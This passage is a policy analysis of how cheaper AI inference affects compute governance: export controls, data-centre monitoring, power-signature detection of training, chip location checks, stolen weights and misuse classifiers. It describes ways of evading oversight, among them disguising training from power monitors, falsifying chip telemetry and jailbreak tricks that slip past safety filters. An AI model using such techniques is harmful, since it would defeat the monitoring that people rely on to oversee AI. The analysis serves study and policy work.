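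OpenRouter's data have other limits. Lisk (2026), who used them for a thesis, points out that they cover only one marketplace. YipitData (2026) notes that its users are probably more sensitive to price than most. The average price fell partly because people switched to cheaper models. Open-weight models now account for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26 per cent of spending. Cheaper models tend to be smaller and so need less compute per token, which means that a 330-fold rise in tokens raises demand for chips by less than 330-fold.

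A temporary discount comes closer to an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI cut the prices of two models between 27 July and 14 August 2026, and daily use of one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose 13.8-fold. If the discount was as large as the 80 per cent cut OpenAI made to Luna's list price, spending on the model nearly tripled, and the elasticity was about 1.6. However, most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other companies' models. Demand for one product responds much more to its price than demand for the whole market does, because buyers can switch from competing products.

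*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, more cautiously puts the short-run price elasticity of demand just above 1. Demirer and his co-authors conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox, but they call the estimate preliminary. The response could be larger in the long run, since companies need time to build products around cheap tokens.

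Recent spending by American businesses is also consistent with an elasticity near 1. Ramp, which runs corporate payment cards, found that the average price its customers paid for tokens fell 41 per cent from March to September 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports. Their spending on tokens rose 42 per cent in July, then only 1.5 per cent across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October it rose 1.65 per cent while the price fell 21 per cent. If both changes happened within the month, the number of tokens grew by 29 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.07. Ramp's economists also looked for signs of agents working around the clock, but Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments.

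Three flat months in one group of customers don't show that demand for chips has peaked. Training, consumers and the AI companies' own agents also add to demand. Világgazdaság reports that rents for AI chips in China were rising in October because agents were using so much computing power. The evidence so far suggests that total demand isn't falling, but it no longer supports the idea that every price cut will bring a much larger rise in use.

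If the elasticity dropped below 1, the controls would become somewhat less effective. Chinese companies could run their existing services on fewer chips each year and move the rest to training. American companies could do so too, but their larger stock of chips would add less to the value of their everyday services. The larger stock would still be an advantage where more computing keeps improving results, as in frontier training or searching millions of lines of code for software flaws.

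Weak demand would also make exports easier to justify under the January rule. An exporter has to show that a sale to China will not delay American orders, which is much easier in a glut than in a shortage. The cap of half the American volume would then be the main limit on quantity, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to push for a higher cap because it would have unsold chips.

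## Can authorities still monitor data centres and cloud customers?

Export controls restrict who may own advanced chips. To enforce these or any other rules about compute, officials need to know where the chips are, who rents them and roughly what they are used for. They can look for large clusters, customers who rent a lot of capacity, and activity that resembles training. A frontier training run is conspicuous in all these ways, but inference is less so, and every gain in efficiency lets the same amount of inference run on fewer chips.

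### Thresholds for clusters and customers

The US executive order of 2023 is best known for its threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, but it also required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each. This requirement covered only clusters in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits a second, which fits a site built for training.

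In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later.

BIS set a much lower threshold in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Under one of the rule's exemptions, exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips with a combined TPP of 3.2 million or more, according to JD Supra. BIS announced within months that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

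| Measure | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Cluster with 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS proposal on cloud customers (2024) | Every foreign customer | No minimum | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| AI Diffusion Rule, notice of shipments (2025) | 3.2 million TPP | 200 | Rescinded |
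| BIS rule on remote access (2026) | More than 12 million TPP for a company based in a restricted country | 760 | In force |

Unlike the 2023 order, the rule on remote access applies equally to inference and training. It exempts only recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify for the exemption.

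Private companies have to do much of the monitoring. A chip seller must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Chips that a data centre installed years ago can also require a new authorisation if it starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review. The rule also covers capacity supplied through intermediaries, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need information about their customers' customers and how they use the chips (*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). Existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

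The legal basis for restricting remote access is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

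The rule adds up capacity across data centres if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition suits training, in which many chips have to work as one. It is less clear how officials should apply it to inference, which needs much less coordination between sites.

Some host countries are starting to collect their own data. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

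### Fewer chips in more places

During training, thousands of chips work on copies of the same model and repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips answering different users' requests don't need to exchange anything. Ord argues that a shift towards inference therefore reduces the need for very large data centres and lets more companies supply the compute. Governments would then learn less about new models by watching the largest sites, and customer checks would have to cover many more providers.

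Efficiency gains also shrink each site, as the table illustrates for a service that generates 500,000 tokens a second. It assumes that quality stays the same and that each chip initially generates 5,000 tokens a second and draws 1.25 kilowatts. The power figure is implied by Sastry and colleagues' example of a 25-megawatt cluster.

| Illustration | Tokens per second per chip | Chips needed | Power, excluding cooling |
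|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 100 | 125 kW |
| After a threefold gain | 15,000 | 33 | 42 kW |
| After a second threefold gain | 45,000 | 11 | 14 kW |
| After a third threefold gain | 135,000 | 4 | 5 kW |

The power in the last row is less than many home electric-car chargers use. A small site would probably not achieve all of these gains, because some methods, such as spreading a model's experts over dozens of chips, work only at large scale.

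In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how easily a government could find chip clusters of different sizes. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. DeepSeek's public service ran on about 1,800 chips in February 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same service at the same quality would need fewer than 100 chips by late 2027.

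DeepSeek itself is unlikely to shrink like this, because demand for its service is likely to grow too. An organisation with a fixed purpose, such as searching for flaws in one kind of software, is the harder case because it needs fewer chips every year.

### An agreement with a limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and the agreement they propose is far stricter than any existing law. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The agreement has three limits on training:

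- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

DeepSeek's V3 would have exceeded the 10^24 limit, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The separate limit for existing models is necessary because between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those models.

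The agreement also limits hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 GB of memory. Scher and colleagues chose this number by working out how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform:

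- 16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore pass the lower limit quite easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

Sixteen chips can do far more at inference. In the LMSYS test, the simpler set-up ran a full copy of V3 on 16 H100s. Judging by the speeds LMSYS reported, those chips could generate nearly 8,000 tokens a second if they did nothing else, or about 680,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep unmonitored inference at that level. Each cut would make the limit harder to enforce, since 16-chip clusters are already difficult to find.

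The limit on memory offers more protection. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, too much for an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues included memory in the definition for a different purpose, to prevent training across many small clusters. Better compression weakens this protection too. They suggest the coalition might have to lower the limit to eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory. V3 would fit within that at 4 bits per parameter, though not at 8.

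Better training methods also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, and conclude that the minimum size of cluster to be monitored would have to fall just as fast. At that rate, after two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 can do today. Ruiloba Portilla finds that extra inference can partly replace training compute, which adds to the problem.

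For this reason, the agreement would also ban research into more efficient AI, including better algorithms for inference. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them, monitor their employment and protect whistleblowers. But a new algorithm has little physical presence compared with a data centre, so the ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Without it, the hardware limit's 16-chip threshold would be out of date within a year or two.

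Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including the loss of some useful AI and a risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### What inspectors can learn about inference

Declared sites could keep running existing models. To check that they did nothing else, the coalition could use resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun some of a site's declared work and compare the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

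One check relies on networking. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the coalition could require slow cables that allow only inference. That difference is narrowing. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across distant sites may make the approach ineffective. Large operators also now use fast links to make inference cheaper, as LMSYS did in its test, and slow cables could eliminate most of that saving.

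Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that a site was running a model, not what the model was doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. AI companies already screen their customers' requests, but it is unclear how comprehensive that screening is or whether it would still work with more capable models.

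The agreement's focus on training assumes that existing models are fairly safe to run. Scher and colleagues thought this was reasonable in August 2025, when models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. They warned that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would need more intrusive controls on inference too. The assumption is weaker now, at least for cyber security, given the attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI described. A coalition that started today would probably need more information about activity at declared sites than the original design requires.

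### Telling training from inference by power use

Training and inference use electricity differently. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months. When many chips pause together, a site's power use can fall to 20–25 per cent of its peak within seconds, and recover just as fast. Power use for inference varies more randomly.

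Training also has a faster rhythm. About once a second, the chips calculate at high power and then use less while they exchange results. Inference has no steady rhythm because the software adds and removes requests at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations of operators who did not try to hide their training, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

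That rate is too high for routine use, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that judges a whole day at once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it caught at least 87 per cent of runs, even when the operator used the most effective disguise they had found. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 per cent.

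These results come from simulated data. The simulations gave the main job 90 per cent of the power available for AI work, so they provide little evidence about sites that split power more evenly among jobs. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used real measurements, but of only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of other work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Power drops because this step is usually limited by memory speed.

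Gargiulo and Kulp also tested the software on four ways of disguising AI training. They tested it on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an additional rule.

Chips already report their own power use and temperature, and collecting these figures would be cheaper than using an external probe. But the operator controls the software that reads them and could falsify them, so Gargiulo and Kulp argue that inspectors should not rely on them alone. An external probe avoids this problem, but it requires access to the hardware and probably continuous supervision. For a large site, a meter on the whole building's power supply would be more practical.

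Both studies try to detect when a model learns, but not the inference that now makes up much of the work of training. None of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings involved reinforcement learning, where this omission matters most.

In the earlier example of a small model trained partly on a larger model's output, a perfect detector would label as inference 92 per cent of the compute used to write the text and train the small model. Under MIRI's agreement, the small model would need approval, but the ban would not apply, because the agreement counts only processes that adjust a model's parameters as training runs. Inspectors would receive the training data, so they could still ask where it came from.

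### Reporting built into chips

If a chip could report its own location, officials would not need to find the building it was in. This would work as well for 16 chips as for 100,000, which makes it more robust to cheaper inference than looking for large sites. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes one method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

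- maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Network delays add to the response time, so the chip is usually much closer than this maximum. Timing replies is therefore better for confirming a chip's country than for finding its address.

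In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of its requirements differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the bill's supporters, reports that it required location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and that existing security practices could count as compliance.

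The Senate then included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator needed to approve keeping it in the final text agreed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, covers remote access by Chinese AI companies and could give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis.

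Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can report where its processors are. In May the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants may become more important as clusters get too small to detect through satellite images or power records.

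Location reports don't include what a chip is computing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that would also report the amount of computation to an international agency, which could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improved. But a count of operations is a poor measure of inference, since some methods make inference cheaper without reducing the number of operations. The agency would have to keep testing how much useful work a given number of operations allowed.

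Secure versions of such hardware don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, and think adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years. If inference becomes three times as efficient each year, a task that needs 1,000 chips now will need about 110 in two years' time and about four in five years' time. Chips sold without secure reporting before secure versions are available will therefore become more useful to whoever holds them, for as long as the chips keep working.

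## Which controls on access to models survive cheap inference?

Cheaper inference leaves most of a developer's own controls intact as long as the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. A developer that runs its own model can inspect every request, check who its customers are, limit how much they use and switch the model off, whereas officials who monitor a data centre may never learn what its chips are computing. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The main barrier left is then the cost of the chips, and cheaper inference lowers it.

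| Control | Only the developer runs the model | Weights are public or stolen | Effect of cheaper inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Developer can require them | Only a cloud company can, if the user rents chips | Fewer users need to rent |
| Filters on requests | Developer can block answers | User can remove them | Developer can afford more checks |
| Limits on use | Developer can cap each account | Only the user's chips set a limit | The same chips do more work |
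| Withdrawal | Possible within hours | Impossible for existing copies | None |

Efficiency gains can weaken even the usage limits that developers set on their own models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the company's largest GPT-5.6 model, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skills with about a third of the output tokens. If a developer's new model made a similar saving and the token cap per account stayed the same, each customer could attempt about three times as many attacks.

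### What a copy of the weights is worth

Ord's argument about stolen weights assumes that training compute stays near the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much inference per task. Stealing the weights would then bring relatively little economic benefit, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less attractive to users and would worry governments less. Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few dangerous answers and can afford a high price for each.

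Efficiency gains reverse the general effect and strengthen the exception. Suppose a fraud is worth $1,000 to a criminal but needs $3,000 of computing on a stolen model, so the weights are useless to that criminal. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same fraud costs $300 and makes a profit of $700.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use only some of the savings described earlier. They can store the weights in fewer bits, add speculative decoding and use better serving software. LMSYS increased the output of DeepSeek's V3 model fivefold per chip without retraining it. Sparse attention and lower parameter counts usually require a new model. The thief could try to distil the stolen model into a smaller one, but that takes more compute and some skill.

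The stolen file also loses value when an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken somewhat more than four months on general skills. If inference gets three times cheaper each year, it gets only 1.7 times cheaper in six months. Efficiency gains made before a theft therefore matter more than later ones. They determine how many groups can run the model straight away, since a thief also benefits from whatever the developer did to make it cheaper to serve.

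Later gains in inference efficiency matter more if nobody publishes an equivalent model, because a stolen copy then stays valuable for longer. They also matter for open-weight releases, which people can keep running on smaller and smaller machines.

### How many copies can run at once

The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The number matters because it limits how much work a new model can do, and so how much it can change, in its first days. It depends on two quantities:

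- copies = tokens per second the chips can generate ÷ tokens per second each copy needs

Suppose a developer's chips can run a million copies of a model. If each task then takes 100 times as many tokens, each copy must generate tokens 100 times as fast to finish in the same time, so the chips can run only 10,000 copies. A later 100-fold gain in efficiency brings the number back to a million.

The developer could instead keep a million copies and run each at a hundredth of the speed. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so each slowed copy would work at 10% to 100% of a person's speed.

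Recovery takes years if it depends on algorithms alone. If they improve threefold a year, the 10,000 copies become 90,000 after two years and reach a million after 4.2. Estimates of the rate range from twofold a year, at which recovery takes 6.6 years, to sixfold, at which it takes 2.6. If new chips also expand the developer's computing capacity 2.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity grew in the year to November 2026, recovery at the threefold rate takes 2.2 years.

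Ord's figures suggest that a recovery of this size has happened before. He wrote in October 2025 that new data centres and better algorithms might already have given leading companies 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres able to serve GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two and a half years earlier.

The number of copies a thief can run changes in the same proportion. With a thousandth of the developer's chips, a thief could run 1,000 copies at first, 10 after the rise in inference per task, and 1,000 again after the efficiency gain. Ten copies might be enough to plan one attack, but a thousand could look for weaknesses in many companies at once.

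Ord sees a possible benefit in the period when copies are scarce. The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the workers they could replace, so policymakers could see these systems demonstrated before the technology had much effect on the economy. Efficiency gains shorten that period, but they may not make the very latest model plentiful, because developers can use each gain for more reasoning per task.

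### American restrictions on new models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new American models, mainly out of concern about cyber security. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was far ahead of others in that field, and had given access only to selected organisations. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine their models before release. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), said the centre had far less staff and computing power than the companies.

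President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order sets no compute threshold and does not authorise mandatory licensing.

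An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the order was meant for models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities, not for every new version.

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power instead. An export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from two versions of a model the company had just released. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access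 to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export control powers for such a purpose.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery. But if its tests were right, the withdrawal denied attackers little that they could not get from other models.

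Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part.

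Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions. A White House official disputed that the administration had given approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI complied two weeks after that action, which fits this reading, although OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the best route to a wider release.

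As far as the public record shows, none of the three measures depended on compute. The June order refers to cyber capabilities, the directive followed a report of a bypass, and the request to OpenAI cited security. The framework could still contain a compute test. The White House finished it in August without publishing it, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

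A capability test stays valid when inference gets cheaper, but the government also needs a way to act on the result. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled access to the model. A similar order against an open-weight developer could stop further downloads from its site, but could not recall copies people already had.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws before attackers have similar tools. The June order also tells agencies to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs.

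Cheaper inference makes the head start more useful. Suppose a software supplier has a month of early access and $10,000 to spend. If checking one program costs $100, the supplier can check 100 programs. If cheaper inference cuts that cost to a third, it can check 300. An attacker will eventually get the same saving, but by then the supplier may have fixed the flaws it found.

This benefit depends on who gets early access. OpenAI objected that limited previews keep the best tools from many of the people who defend computer systems. A preview for 20 companies may protect their own and their customers' software, but a small utility outside the group gains little until the repairs reach it.

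### The cost of screening every request

Developers screen the use of their main models with classifiers, which are smaller AI models that look for dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's first large system of this kind, in which one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer. To estimate the extra computing, Anthropic's researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from the company's public service and counted the tokens that the classifiers would have to process.

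According to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an AI chip, the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference. Chips that could serve 100 users without the classifiers could therefore serve only about 81 with them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that cost. Attackers had learned to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless on its own, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic first built a classifier that read each answer together with the request, which made such tricks easier to spot but cost about 50 per cent more.

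A cheaper classifier placed in front of the stronger one checks all traffic and passes on about 10 per cent of it. The cheaper classifier can raise many false alarms because the stronger one makes the final decision. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this arrangement cut the cost of screening by a factor of 5.4. The updated strong classifier alone cut it by a factor of three, so more than half of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from ordinary gains in inference efficiency.

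The last step replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. While the main model writes, it produces lists of numbers that represent the text. The probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the main model has already calculated the numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues also combined a probe with the strong classifier in the second stage. The complete system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read whole exchanges.

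The table converts these ratios into approximate overheads, starting from the original 23.7 per cent. It also gives the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Screening system | Added inference cost | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
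|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 24% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | About 36% | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a strong one | About 7% | 9 |
| Probe, then a strong classifier and a probe | About 1% | Lowest of the four |

The final figure agrees with Anthropic's own estimate, reported in *Exstill*, of roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost, partly because Anthropic tested its own product. Testers also found too few serious weaknesses to compare the two systems reliably. They found two in the single classifier, when the old rate would have produced about four, so luck could explain much of the difference.

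Other developers use similar methods. Google DeepMind has put probes on Gemini to detect cyber misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes were better than language models at detecting requests hidden in ciphers. The one per cent figure doesn't cover all supervision. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI also checks its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and that OpenAI says this takes significant compute.

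Cheap inference also helps attackers search for gaps in these filters. In the test of the third system in the table, people found about one serious weakness per 114,000 queries. If each query produced 1,000 output tokens at Sol's launch price of $30 per million, those queries would cost about $3,400. An automated search might need more or fewer queries, but price alone would not stop a well-funded group. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the main test used automated tools and a lot of effort to break this system with a technique that worked across many questions.

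The developer has two advantages over an attacker. First, the attacker has to use the developer's own service to search for an attack that works, and a long series of suspicious requests can lead to a ban. OpenAI, for instance, reviews flagged activity across a customer's conversations. Second, the developer can run the same search before releasing the model. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to look for attacks on GPT-5.6 that would work in many situations.

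Even a successful attack may not be worth the trouble, because hiding requests and answers from a filter can make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with each of two tricks that attackers use for this. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 with one trick and 32 with the other. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which fits on a gaming card and has no outside filter, scored 74 per cent. A science test is only a rough guide to dangerous skills, and other tricks may do less damage. But as open-weight models improve and get cheaper to run, attackers have less reason to try to get past a closed model's filters, and strengthening those filters prevents less harm.

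Screening for misuse is now so cheap to run that its main drawback may be the disruption to legitimate users. Anthropic's first system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the newest one flagged 0.05 per cent. At 100 million requests a day, even the newest system's rate would mean 50,000 interruptions. Anthropic chose a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 and accepted that it would block more harmless work. Cheaper inference can ease this problem by making a second check more affordable. When GPT-5.6's classifiers detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, OpenAI can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the whole conversation and decides whether to release the answer.

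## What could replace or supplement fixed thresholds?

Most compute rules set a fixed threshold, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Lawmakers could adjust the threshold, measure something other than training compute, or attach duties to companies instead of models. An ideal trigger for legal duties would be measurable before a model exists, be hard to game, remain effective as efficiency improves, and burden few firms unnecessarily. No proposal so far does well on all four criteria.

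### Raising or lowering the number

Pistillo and colleagues want every compute threshold to come with a way to update it. Lawmakers who want to cover only the few most capable models at any given time have to raise the threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing. If they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, they have to lower it, because better methods let developers reach that capability with less compute.

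- threshold that follows the frontier = original threshold × (annual growth of the largest runs)^years
- threshold that follows a fixed danger = original threshold ÷ (annual gain in training efficiency)^years

A threshold that rises with frontier training compute soon diverges from one that tracks a fixed danger. Training compute for notable models has historically doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would have risen to 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. A threshold tracking a fixed danger would then have dropped to 4.6 × 10^24 by 2026, about 1,400 times lower than the first.

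A newer estimate of efficiency growth is lower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the experiments covered only pre-training, and the largest used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American thresholds. The estimate therefore excludes improvements in reinforcement learning and any that appear only at larger scales.

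| Annual gain in training efficiency | Basis | 10^26 FLOP in 2023 becomes, in 2026 | Chip rental at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 1.5 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^24 | $5.2 million |
| 3-fold | Estimate used in MIRI's draft agreement | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |

The main drawback of lowering the threshold is that the law reaches ever smaller developers, as the last column shows. If the threshold were lowered 2.8-fold a year, a training run at the threshold would cost about $240,000 after six years, even if chip rents stayed the same. Many university groups could afford that.

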